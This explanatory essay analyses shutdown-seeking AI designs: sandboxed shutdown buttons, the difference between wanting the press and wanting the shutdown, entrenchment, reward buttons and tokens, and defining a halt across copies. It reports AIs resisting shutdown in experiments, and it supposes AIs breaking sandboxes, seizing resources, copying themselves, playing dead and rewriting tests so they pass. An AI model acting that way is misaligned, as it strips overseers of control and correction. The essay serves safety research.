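# Shutdown buttons for AI that wants to be switched off: whether the button must stop the system, and whether the goal should be the press or the shutdown

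## Why anyone would give an AI the goal of being switched off

A shutdown-seeking AI is one whose designers have given it the goal of being switched off. Its proponents in AI safety research intend it as a failsafe. The designers make shutdown hard to reach, so an AI of roughly the expected ability cannot reach it and does ordinary work instead. A far more capable AI can, and they hope it will shut itself down before it does any harm. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gave the idea its first formal treatment, using an idealised learning agent that seeks its own end if its rewards are negative and avoids it if they are positive. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, made a philosophical case for building such systems, and Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, worked out a physical arrangement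 for them.

The case for giving an AI the goal of being switched off starts from the argument that an AI with almost any other goal has a reason to keep itself running.

### Why a harmless goal gives an AI reason to avoid the off-switch

A final goal is something an AI wants for its own sake, while a sub-goal is something it pursues only as a means. Here, "wants" means that the system picks its actions by how well they serve the goal, whether or not it has feelings. A final goal need not be sensible. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

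In the standard model, an agent pursuing a goal under uncertainty maximizes expected utility. Utility measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 4 is less than 5, the walker takes the umbrella.

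The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied this kind of reasoning to a machine that fetches coffee, in a passage that Conitzer quotes: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose, for illustration, that delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot and every other outcome is worth 0. The robot delivers with probability 0.98 if it keeps running, and there is a 5 percent chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it leaves its off-switch alone, its expected utility is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. If it first disables the switch, and the lost time lowers its chance of delivery to 0.97, its expected utility is 0.97, so it disables the switch. The robot assigns no value to survival itself; it avoids shutdown only because shutdown means no coffee. If a switch-off is unlikely enough, disabling the switch is not worth the lost time. With a 0.5 percent chance of a switch-off, leaving the switch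 alone has an expected utility of about 0.975, which is more than 0.97, so the robot leaves it alone.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that almost any utility function gives an agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it can get more of whatever it values by continuing to run. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a similar result in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates their theorem with an agent that can turn left into one room, turn right into another, or shut down for good. Once shut down, the agent can't reach any other state, so "most" reward functions, in the theorem's technical sense, rank shutdown below either room.

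There is dispute over how far this argument applies to real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an AI may have many final goals, some of which, such as respect for human preferences, can give it reasons not to stay on. Survival may therefore help with one goal without being worth pursuing overall. The argument is even weaker for the situations that matter most, because a catastrophe would prevent an AI from achieving many of the goals it might have.

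Experiments with current models also give mixed results. In *SURVAIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a simulated person give an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or pass its work to a replacement, and then checked what the agent did with its software tools. Across 15 models, the agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed in 26.4 percent of episodes, ranging from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues count such behaviour whatever its cause, so the figures do not establish that the models were reasoning like the coffee robot. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, models working through a list of mathematics problems learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable of the thirteen models got round the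 shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. But when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Clearer instructions often help with today's systems, but the proposal for shutdown-seeking AI concerns a future system on which they might not work.

### Turning the incentive round

A common safety plan is to watch an AI's general ability and switch it off if that ability becomes dangerous. Conitzer observes that by then it may be too late to stop the AI from preventing its own shutdown. Even if the AI lets people switch it off, they must judge correctly when to do so, and then act on that judgment despite the temptation to keep using a useful AI.

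If the coffee robot's designers make being off worth *s*, with delivered coffee still worth 1, then leaving the switch alone is worth 0.931 + 0.05*s*, disabling it is still worth 0.97, and pressing it immediately is worth *s*. The robot disables the switch if *s* is below 0.78 and switches itself off if *s* is above 0.98. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that an agent will accept a loss elsewhere to prevent the press if the value of shutdown is too low, and to bring the press about if it is too high. They regarded both as failures and looked for a balance at which the AI neither seeks nor resists shutdown. A shutdown-seeking design deliberately sets the value high and makes the switch hard for the AI to reach.

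Conitzer calls the result a shutdown safety valve. A boiler's safety valve opens when the pressure reaches a certain level, and an AI with this goal shuts itself down when it becomes too capable, because it wants to. The valve is also a kind of tripwire, which in AI safety is a check that detects a dangerous ability or action so that the system can be stopped. Designers of ordinary tripwires may not know what to look for. An AI that wants to avoid detection can also hide the ability or action, but one with a goal of shutdown has a motive to set the tripwire off.

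Martin and colleagues went further, suggesting that an agent built to seek its own end would need no explicit tripwire condition, because it would destroy itself once it was competent enough. That seems too optimistic, since somebody still has to decide how hard shutdown should be, and that decision sets a condition. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a 2023 forum post named after a cartoon character whose ultimate aim is to cease existing, proposes a puzzle whose solution lets the AI shut itself down. The puzzle must be hard enough that the AI normally does its task, yet easy enough that the AI solves it long before it can do anything drastic. Such a puzzle may not exist, because any puzzle that stops a dangerous AI in time might also stop every useful one.

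### Conitzer's two sandboxes

Conitzer proposes several ways for the AI to get itself switched off, each matched to an ability that would worry the designers. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that limit what a program can reach. The designers make the inner sandbox just strong enough that an escape would start to concern them. Just outside it is the shutdown button, presumably a virtual one, which should be extremely simple, fast and reliable. The outer sandbox surrounds both the AI and the button, and the designers make it as difficult and slow to break out of as they can.

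The AI also needs some contact with the world to be useful, so it gets a restricted interface that might carry only text messages. This interface limits how secure the outer sandbox can be, because an AI that can send text can try to talk a person into changing the computers it runs on, however good the sandbox is otherwise.

One way out addresses the worry that the AI might gain unrestricted access to the web. The designers put up a public website, arrange for a single visit to it to open the inner sandbox, and tell the AI about it. Once the AI can cause arbitrary website visits, whether directly or through a human helper, it can reach the button at once and has no need to do anything else with its new access. For the worry that the AI might manipulate people, Conitzer suggests puzzles about what other people believe and intend. Solving them opens the inner sandbox, and they should be easier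 than manipulating anyone. They should also be puzzles that an AI solves either quickly or never. Otherwise, an AI that people had come to depend on might solve one after years of work and suddenly shut down.

The AI is also instructed to shut down quickly and gracefully, preferably through the inner sandbox. The instructions treat breaking the outer sandbox as the wrong way to reach shutdown. The list of ways out is the weak point, because if the designers overlook a dangerous ability, an AI may acquire it and still be unable to reach the button. Conitzer concedes that the designers may not get every such judgment right.

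### Getting useful work from an AI that wants to stop

Conitzer describes two ways to make the AI useful in the meantime. The designers can give it a secondary objective to pursue when it cannot get itself shut down. Or they can give it no other goal and promise to shut it down if it does a reasonable job.

If the AI also has a secondary objective, its behaviour depends on how the two goals trade off. Suppose being shut down is worth 100 more to the AI than carrying on, and an hour of useful work is worth 1. An hour of escape attempts with a probability *p* of success is worth 100*p*, so the AI works when *p* is below 1 percent and tries to escape when it is higher. A weak AI would soon run out of promising ideas and turn to the task. But if shutdown took absolute priority, no amount of work could outweigh even a one-in-a-million chance of escape, and the AI might never start the task. Conitzer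 recognises that the AI could waste effort on escape attempts, but expects that designers can make giving up after a short while clearly the best choice.

If the designers instead promise to shut the AI down in return for doing the task, the AI works purely as a means to shutdown, so it has to believe the promise. Suppose it thinks the designers will keep their word with probability 0.95, and that a failed escape would void the deal. It will then work whether its chance of escaping is 1 percent or 90 percent, because both are below 95 percent. But the tripwire is meant to catch an AI that can probably escape, so a credible promise can make the tripwire less effective. The designers can reduce the problem by not penalising failed attempts, or by making the AI want to stop soon, so that hours of work make the deal less attractive.

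Goldstein and Robinson's version relies on the promise of shutdown. Their AI's only final goal is to be shut down, and they place it in what they call an unfriendly environment, which prevents shutdown until the AI develops a dangerous ability. In their main example, that ability is hacking. The designers lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack cryptographic codes, and they offer the AI access to the safe in exchange for completing tasks. The AI does the tasks unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so it never uses the skill against anyone else.

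Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft required that the AI be able to shut down "if, and only if" it developed a dangerous ability. The journal version keeps the "if" but treats the "only if" as an ideal. The change is sensible because an AI that finds an easy way to stop is less useful, but a dangerous AI that cannot stop defeats the purpose of the design.

### Two design questions and three possible goals

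Both designs rely on a shutdown button, which is any physical or software mechanism that its makers intend to stop the AI. Conitzer asks whether pressing the button must actually stop the AI. A button that does is called a halting button. Another kind of button could just record the press or alert the staff, and leave the AI running.

The other question is what exactly the AI should want, and the examples from Goldstein and Robinson show how easily the answer shifts. In the case of the safe, they give the AI the goal of pressing a button. In another case, the AI is to shut down by means of a particular protocol stored on a website. In a third, a robot in a locked room simply has the goal of shutting down, and finds a button on the other side of the door. Conitzer separates the possibilities:

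- The press goal is the final goal that the button be pressed, whatever follows.
- The shutdown goal is the final goal of being shut down, by whatever route.
- The combined goal is the final goal of pressing the button and being shut down by that press.

They come apart only when something unplanned happens:

| What happens | Press goal | Shutdown goal | Combined goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI presses the button and the press stops it | achieved | achieved | achieved |
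| The AI presses the button and keeps running | achieved | not achieved | not achieved |
| Something else stops the AI, with no press | not achieved | achieved | not achieved |
| The AI presses a dead button, and something else stops it later | achieved | achieved | not achieved |

An AI that leaves the inner sandbox and presses a working button satisfies all three goals at once. A designer who has seen only this behavior therefore cannot tell which goal the AI has.

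## What goes wrong if the AI keeps running after the press

Conitzer thinks that the button must really stop the AI, because an AI that is still running after the press can go on acting. It might acquire a lot of resources or press the button many times to make sure that the press happened. A button that leaves the AI running does have some appeal. If the press only has to reveal that the AI has become dangerously capable, an alarm in the staff room is enough, and a false alarm doesn't shut down a working system.

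Both of these come from doubt about whether the press worked. An AI that wanted as many presses as possible would also have a reason to keep running, even if it had no such doubt.

### How doubt about a single press keeps an AI busy

Conitzer gives the examples without the reasoning behind them, but Goldstein and Robinson supply it for an AI that makes paperclips. They call it entrenchment when an AI has reached its goal but keeps spending effort and resources on making sure. They argue that entrenchment follows from three assumptions: the AI maximizes expected utility; it gives every possible event some probability above zero, so it is never completely certain that it has succeeded; and it values nothing beyond reaching its goal, so it doesn't mind how much extra effort it spends. Under these assumptions, an AI with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips will carry on after the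 thousandth. Even when it has made a million and is 99.999 percent confident that it has succeeded, it can gain a little by making more or checking again. Eventually its demand for resources brings it into competition with people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar point in his 2016 talk *AI Alignment*, with the example of a robot that fills a cauldron. The robot's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. More water always makes it very slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, so the robot has no reason to stop pouring, even though the job seems to have an end.

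The same thing happens with a button. Suppose the AI's final goal is that at least one press happens, worth 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. After one press the AI is 99 percent sure it has succeeded, with a 1 percent chance that the press failed to register. If a second press has the same chance of failing, independently of the first, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the AI is now 99.99 percent sure. A third press brings it to 99.9999 percent. Each press adds a hundredth of what the previous one added, but it always adds something, and the AI has no other goal, so it keeps pressing.

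An AI that just presses its button all day is wasteful but not very dangerous. The danger comes from doubts that pressing can't settle. Suppose the AI knows that its press registered, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that this button is a decoy and the real one is somewhere else. A thousand more presses would leave its confidence at 99 percent, because pressing a decoy never works. It has to investigate instead, perhaps by tracing the wiring, reading the designers' messages or breaking out of the outer sandbox to look at the machinery. If an investigation has a 50 percent chance of exposing a decoy and leading the AI to the real button, it raises the probability of success from 99 to 99.5 percent. Another with the same odds raises it to 99.75 percent. Investigating takes computing power and access, and people may try to prevent it, so the AI has a reason to acquire resources and get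 people out of the way.

An expected utility maximizer doesn't value greater certainty for its own sake, so it has reason to check whether it succeeded only if it could do something about a failure. If it could never reach another button, investigating would be useless. But an AI that is still running and has already escaped one sandbox can usually try again.

The AI eventually stops if each act carries a penalty, say 0.001. The second press adds 0.0099 to the probability of success, almost ten times the penalty, so the AI makes it. A third would add only 0.000099, about a tenth of the penalty, so the AI doesn't make it. With the possible decoy, the first three investigations add 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.00125, so the AI carries them out. A fourth would add 0.000625, which is less than the penalty, so the AI stops after the third.

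A secondary objective can give the AI a reason to stop checking that the button has been pressed, because checking takes time away from useful work. But if the press has absolute priority over that work, the AI will still keep checking forever.

A penalty for each act also leaves a loophole, because it limits how many things the AI does, while the designers mostly care about how big those things are. For a single penalty of 0.001, the AI could start a program that carries out a million investigations, or build a second AI to do them.

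### When every press counts

An AI might instead want as many presses as possible. It could learn this by accident if its training rewards every press. Goldstein and Robinson warn of a similar accident, in which an AI trained to want shutdown learns to maximize the number of times it shuts down. They think such an AI would be particularly likely to entrench itself.

Researchers usually value an endless series of presses with a discount factor, which makes each later reward count for a little less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the first press is worth 1, the second 0.99 and the third 0.9801. An AI that presses once per step forever gets a total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while an AI halted by its first press gets 1. An AI with a halting button would therefore have a strong motive to disable the halting effect so that it could keep pressing. If the button never halts the AI, it can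 already get the full 100, and its motive is to make sure it can keep pressing.

Suppose there is a 1 percent risk at each step that somebody cuts the power. This reduces the value of future presses by a further factor of 0.99 per step, so their total value falls from 100 to 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50. Making the power supply perfectly safe would restore the lost 50, and the AI would stop pressing for up to 34 steps to do it. If the work took longer, the AI would do better to keep pressing and accept the risk.

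How much the AI would sacrifice depends heavily on how far ahead it looks:

| Discount factor per step | Value of pressing forever | Value with a 1 percent risk of a power cut per step | Most steps of pressing it would give up to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.25 | 34 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 216 |

A very impatient AI would not give up even one press to protect itself, while a patient one would spend a long time preparing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly speculates that for patient agents in general, those with a discount factor close to 1, the best strategies for most goals involve surviving and gathering large amounts of power and resources. The arithmetic above assumes that the AI can secure its power supply. Still, a goal meant to get the AI switched off has given it the same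 reason to stay on as the coffee robot.

Learning systems have long tended to exploit rewards that they can collect repeatedly. The best-known case is a boat in the video game Coast Runners. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes recalls how the boat racked up points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the race course. Programmers can fix this by adding waypoints to the reward or removing the objects that give points, then retraining the boat. Byrnes expects such repairs to keep working until an AI can foresee them and plan around them, which the boat could not do.

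Something similar can happen to agents rewarded for curiosity or for controlling their surroundings. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent rewarded for control might get stuck on a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to manipulate and responds at once. The paper suggests giving the agent a limited supply of energy, so that it has to leave the switch to find more. That would break the loop, but the agent would then have a reason to secure its energy supply, as the button-presser does.

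More recent reward hacking, where a system gets its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, often doesn't involve repetition. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that earns points when its code passes a set of tests, and replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. It may need to do this only once. Designers of a shutdown button therefore need to be careful about what counts as a press. If the AI's reward comes from a record in a log file, the AI may write to the log instead of pressing the button.

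### What reward buttons suggest

The most closely studied buttons that leave a system running are reward buttons. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes considers an AI that learns from rewards (reinforcement learning) and gets them when someone presses a physical button on a wall. He argues that after a few presses the AI will want more, much as a person can become addicted to a drug. Its owners can then offer a press in exchange for work. In one example, they give the AI $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw a billion dollars from the same account. They wait a year before pressing so that lawyers and accountants can look for foul play.

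Goldstein and Robinson offer their shutdown-seeking AI the same bargain, but here the AI is still running after the button is pressed, and it wants another press.

Byrnes thinks the arrangement could produce a great deal of useful work until the AI became able to take over the button. He is less sure what would happen then. The AI might force people to press the button repeatedly, or drug them until they wanted to. It might build a robot to do the pressing, or build more buttons and connect them all to itself. It would probably also want to kill most or all of humanity, if it could, because people might interfere with its buttons. He is unsure because such an AI judges a plan by what it has learned to value so far. The actual reward corrects that judgment only after the plan has been carried out, which is too late if the plan can't be undone.

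A reader of the post doubted that the AI would want presses for long. The reader argued that people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug, and that a more intelligent AI might likewise come to treat its craving as foreign and remove it. Byrnes replied that people have other desires that compete with their desire for the drug, and that the designers of a reward button should first remove the AI's competing desires. This answers the objection for an AI with a single drive, but it is less reassuring for an AI that is designed to have a competing secondary objective.

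Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a more general reason to expect trouble. Suppose people give an agent a large reward to tell it that they like something about the world, and leave it to work out what. One hypothesis is that they like the thing itself. Another is that only the sending of the reward matters, and no observation can refute this, because the reward arrives whenever the first hypothesis predicts it. An agent that acts on the second hypothesis has a reason to take control of how its reward is sent. In an article for a general audience in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

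Their argument concerns an idealised agent and may have little bearing on current language models. Byrnes thinks today's chatbots get most of their behaviour from imitating human text, and that his worries apply to future systems that learn mainly by pursuing rewards. But the shutdown safety valve is also meant for future systems, so the reward button is a fair comparison.

### Bostrom's inert button and secret tokens

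Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests two ways to make such incentives safer, in a passage that Byrnes quotes. One is to give the AI the final goal that a certain red button is never pressed. Because the AI objects to the press itself and not to its effects, the button can be made of Play-Doh. The AI doesn't have to be able to find out whether anyone has pressed it, as long as it believes that a press is less likely if it does what its owners want.

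An inert button is cheap to build and can't malfunction, but uncertainty is a problem for this goal too. The AI can never be certain that nobody will press the button tomorrow, so it has a reason to destroy the button or remove everyone who might press it. The scheme works only while the AI is unable to do these things, yet a safety valve is meant for an AI powerful enough to do them.

Bostrom's other suggestion replaces the button with secret number sequences, or tokens, which the designers generate in advance and make the AI value. The AI can't produce them by tampering with its own reward signal. People store the tokens where they can destroy them quickly, and hand them out steadily as long as the AI cooperates. The first token gives the AI 99 percent of all the utility it can ever have, the second gives it 99 percent of the remainder, and so on. If the maximum utility is 1, the tokens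 are worth 0.99, 0.0099, 0.000099 and so on.

This makes rebellion unattractive, because the next token provides almost all the value the AI can get. Bostrom supposes that rebelling carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing that token, and cooperating less than 1 percent. On the simplifying assumption that an AI that loses the next token gets no others, rebellion is worth at most 0.98, even if success would bring the AI every token. Cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the first token alone, so the AI cooperates. But the margin is small, and Bostrom recognised that the AI might not trust its owners. If it thinks there is a 3 percent chance that they will break their word, cooperation is worth at most 0.97 and rebellion may be the better choice.

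The same steep decline could also make the AI stop working. If a day of work lowers its utility by 0.001, it will work for the first and second tokens but not the third, which adds less than a tenth of that amount. If the value of each extra token fell more slowly, the AI would work for longer but would also gain more by seizing the supply.

Byrnes considers Bostrom's proposal outdated because nobody can simply give a modern AI a utility function. He thinks reinforcement learning could make the idea of tokens workable, and that dividing the keys among several people would help. But he rates the result as only slightly better than a button on a wall.

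### Exact counts, deadlines and other repairs

If the AI keeps running after the press, its designers want it to have a goal it can finish. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes AI for tasks that it can accomplish once and for all, with limited time, space and effort. Getting the button pressed once may not be such a task, because a small goal doesn't guarantee a small effort, as the cauldron example shows. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that the AI may stop once nothing it can do would raise its chance of success. Several changes to the goal might bring it to that point.

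**An exact count.** The AI's goal could be exactly one press. If the first press has a 99 percent chance of having registered, a second blind press would lower the probability of exactly one registered press from 0.99 to about 0.02, so the AI doesn't press again. It may still check whether the first press registered, as Goldstein and Robinson point out with an AI that counts and recounts its paperclips. Being able to press again if a reliable check shows a failure raises its chance of success to 0.9999. Unlike the original goal, an exact count also gives the AI a reason to guard or break the button, because anyone who presses it later, for example to test it, would push the count past one.

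The goal could have a deadline, such as at least one press before noon. After noon, nothing the AI does can change whether a press happened in time, so it can stop. Goldstein and Robinson note that the AI might be unsure of the time, but this gives it little reason to keep pressing. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that its clock is fast and noon is still to come. Another press helps only if this is true and the earlier press also failed. If the chance of that failure is 1 percent, another press is worth about 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, and even a small penalty for effort outweighs that.

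For a single press, combining a deadline with a penalty is probably the best of these repairs. It works poorly for a safety valve, however, because nobody knows when the AI will become dangerous. An AI that wants to press the button by Friday has no reason to press it if it becomes dangerous the following week. The designers could renew the goal every day, but an AI that cares about tomorrow's press as well as today's has a reason to keep itself running until then. An AI that cares only about today avoids this problem, but can't be motivated by the promise of a press next year. In his essay on the era of experience, Byrnes similarly objects that short-term rewards reduce the motive to seize power by giving up the long-term planning that would make the AI useful.

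**Limiting utility** doesn't help with an AI that wants at least one press, because its utility is already limited to 1 and it entrenches itself anyway. It does help with an AI that counts presses. If successive presses are worth 0.99, 0.0099 and so on, like Bostrom's tokens, everything after the first press is worth at most 0.01, and a modest penalty for effort is enough to stop the AI. Without a penalty, the AI will still pursue the remaining 0.01.

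The designers could tell the AI to stop as soon as it is 99 percent sure that the button has been pressed, which would prevent the second press. But if the AI starts out 98 percent sure, it could pass the threshold either by glancing at the wiring or by taking over the data centre, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer the glance.

**A penalty for side effects** is the obvious way to stop an AI from doing one enormous thing to avoid losing utility on many small ones. MIRI's cauldron talk describes a robot that loses utility in proportion to its impact on the world, and explains why that impact is hard to define. If the robot counts how many things it disturbs, the penalty stops working once it learns about gravity, because every movement then counts as disturbing everything. If it compares the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, it may try to make people believe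 that it did nothing. This would be a particular problem for an alarm button, because the staff's reaction to the alarm is a large side effect of the press. The penalty therefore gives the AI a reason to press the button and silence the alarm.

All of these repairs also assume that the AI pursues the goal as its designers wrote it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how well two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, respected goals with limits. Over 100 steps, a model had to keep a quantity close to a target of 100 while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity, but with two they often behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption by 5 units at almost every step and finished 10,978 above the target.

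Entrenchment can't explain this, because the models could see at every step that they had overshot. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several other causes, such as a model starting to copy its own recent actions instead of following the instructions. They also gave the models two quantities to increase, each worth less the more of it they had, so it was best to balance the two. In one run Claude 3.5 Haiku still put everything into one quantity for the last 90 steps. A hint about balance helped but didn't fix the problem. The models are old and weak by late-2026 standards, and the published runs are illustrations, with no overall failure rate. But a valve with a secondary objective also requires an AI to handle two goals at once, and it would be unwise to assume that a limit written into the instructions will hold.

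Newer agents can also keep working after they have succeeded. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common failure in which an agent keeps searching the same topic after it has found the key information. In teams of agents, the one that verifies results may keep rejecting answers that already meet the goal, and the repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure. This looks much like entrenchment, but the paper gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that a temporary sub-goal, such as searching or checking, has displaced the task. An AI that had to confirm its own button press could fall into the same habit without calculating any probabilities.

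### A satisfied AI is still running

Even if the entrenchment problem were fully fixed, another would remain. Suppose the AI presses the button once, achieving its press goal, and turns to its secondary objective. It is now outside the inner sandbox, with the ability that worried its designers. The press goal no longer restrains it, and its remaining objective gives it the usual reason to avoid being switched off.

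If the AI keeps running after the press, the staff have been alerted but must still switch off a capable AI that would rather continue. Conitzer proposed the safety valve because people might be too late to do that.

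## Making the press stop the system, and what the AI may do first

If people may be too slow to stop an AI after it presses the button, the press itself has to stop the AI. Ending one program may not be enough, because an advanced AI may consist of many programs, including some it started itself. If the button misses one of them, part of the AI keeps running.

### What a halt has to reach

An AI that runs an online shop might consist of forty instances of the same model, all answering customers. Together they have written a script that changes prices every night, queued an email for Monday, and trained a smaller model to sort complaints. One instance then gets out of the inner sandbox and presses the button. If the press ends only that instance, the other thirty-nine keep answering customers. Even if it ends all forty, the script still changes the prices, the email still goes out, and the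 smaller model keeps sorting complaints.

A complete halt would stop all of these. It wouldn't have to destroy the model, because a file of model weights (the numbers that training produces) does nothing until a program loads it.

In a comment on Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft, Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, doubted that such a halt can be defined. Branwen gave the example of AutoGPT, a program that pursues a goal by calling a language model repeatedly, and asked what it would mean for a swarm of such calls to shut "itself" down. Each call ends once it has produced a fragment of text, before anything acts on that text. Between calls, no model is running, but the surrounding program is. If the model runs on another company's servers, it is unclear what the agent could switch off. Branwen also asked whether a compressed, retrained or merged version of the model would still be the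 same AI.

Goldstein replied that some designs offer a natural definition of shutdown. Generative agents, simulated characters driven by a language model, record their experiences in a "memory stream", and such an agent could count as shut down once it stops adding to the record. Branwen answered that an agent with a frozen memory stream can still act, for example by writing scripts that find vulnerable computers and copy the agent onto them. It could also keep the same record in another file. In their paper, Goldstein and Robinson suggest a different definition, under which an AI is shut down when its use of computing power falls below a threshold. An AI could also meet this definition while still running, by moving its work to machines that nobody is metering.

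Goldstein also expected an AI with human-level general intelligence to have some representation of itself, which designers could use to define shutdown. Branwen doubted that there is any fact about what counts as the AI for it to represent. Strictly speaking, two versions of a model that compute different functions are different things, so an AI that reads its goal strictly can ignore all its variants. A looser rule would count anything as part of the AI if leaving it running would be bad for people. But to apply this rule, the AI would already have to know what is bad for people, which is the harder problem the shutdown goal was supposed to avoid.

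This objection is more serious for the AI's goal than for the button. Engineers can build a button that stops everything running on the AI's accounts, whether or not it all counts as one AI. That would stop some harmless programs, but it requires no judgment about identity or harm. But an AI that wants "itself" shut down has to decide what that includes, and it may decide differently from the engineers.

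### When the AI and the button disagree about what the AI is

Goldstein's later work treats the boundary as an unsolved problem. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask which entity holds an AI's goals. It might be a model, a single conversation, or a group of programs with a shared memory. If each conversation has its own goals, it has reason to resist being ended, but if all instances of a model share their goals, it doesn't, because the others carry on.

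An AI that seeks shutdown has the opposite incentives. Suppose one of the shop's forty instances presses a button that stops only the instance that pressed it. If the AI regards all forty as itself, the press has achieved very little, and the remaining instances have a reason to find and stop each other. If each instance cares only about its own end, the one that pressed has what it wanted, and the other thirty-nine must each reach the button separately. A button that stops all forty satisfies both kinds of AI if no copies exist elsewhere.

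Arbel and colleagues would call the second kind of goal indexical, meaning that it counts as achieved only if the agent itself achieves it. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it.

In a footnote to the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that believes it is identical with all its copies or with similar versions of itself. Such an AI might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that every copy or version had shut down. It would face the same doubt as the AI that suspects its button is a decoy, because it could never rule out a copy on some forgotten machine.

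Very narrow ideas of what counts as survival cause trouble too. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that thinks it undergoes a kind of death when it splits in two, and one that thinks it ceases to exist whenever it changes. The first could reach its shutdown goal by copying itself, which would leave two AIs running, and the second could do so by editing a line of its own memory.

There is a little evidence about how current models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown less when the instructions asked it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The inference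 is weak, because the warning combined two claims, and a model that didn't care about copies might still react to the second.

### Programs and successors that outlast the AI

An AI might also build other AIs that don't want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that builds specialised AIs to help it make paperclips, after its owners promise to shut it down once it has made enough. They don't think such helpers are a serious problem, because the AI would face the same risk its own designers faced, that a new AI might learn the wrong goal. It would therefore want to make its helpers safe, and giving them the shutdown goal is a general way to do that.

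Branwen asked why the AI would care what a different AI does after the shutdown. A goal about its own shutdown gives it no reason to care. Another reader of the draft described a possible failure in which the designers offer an AI access to the button in exchange for writing a research assistant, itself an AI. The easiest way to earn that access may be to keep the assistant under control only until people have checked it. After they approve the assistant and let its maker shut down, the assistant starts working to escape.

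Goldstein and Robinson's reply works only while the first AI is still running, because that AI is the only one with a reason to stop its helpers from interfering with its shutdown.

Branwen added that selection favours successors that lack the goal of shutting down. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 variants of itself and 99 percent inherit the goal. If all the variants can reach a button, 990 stop. The ten that keep running all lack the goal, and any later variants will descend from them.

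A button could stop the AI and everything it has built. This is fine for helpers, but if the designers asked the AI to build another AI, they would lose that too. Before letting the first AI shut down, they would have to treat the new one as a separate system, with its own checks and button.

Defining the system to be stopped by its resources may be more practical than defining it by its identity. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that owns the computing power and other property a group of AIs needs and can act only with a secure digital certificate. They intend it for assigning legal responsibility, but a halting button could use the same boundary. Revoking the certificate and switching off the corporation's computers would stop every copy and successor inside it, though not a copy on a computer that the AI had broken into. Conitzer's design has to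 act before the AI can make such copies. Conitzer counts spinning off additional AIs among the dangerous abilities, so an AI should find a way to the button before it can do this.

### Safe states and playing dead

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) offer a formal way to write these conditions into the definition of a halt. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions and chance determine how it moves from state to state. Some states are "safe", and an agent that enters one can never leave.

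The designers choose which states count as safe. They can require, for example, that the agent has shut down within five minutes of being deployed, or that it has shut down without creating any remote sub-agents. An AI that copies itself to another computer and then stops has not reached a safe state under the second definition. Gunter and colleagues concede that the creation of sub-agents may be difficult to quantify in practice, and designers still have to find a way to check for it.

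In the model, the agent can also fail in a way that Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead", by entering a state that closely resembles a safe one but that it can leave. In their example, the agent has a small chance of leaving at each step. If that chance is 0.1 percent, the agent appears shut down for 1,000 steps on average and then resumes.

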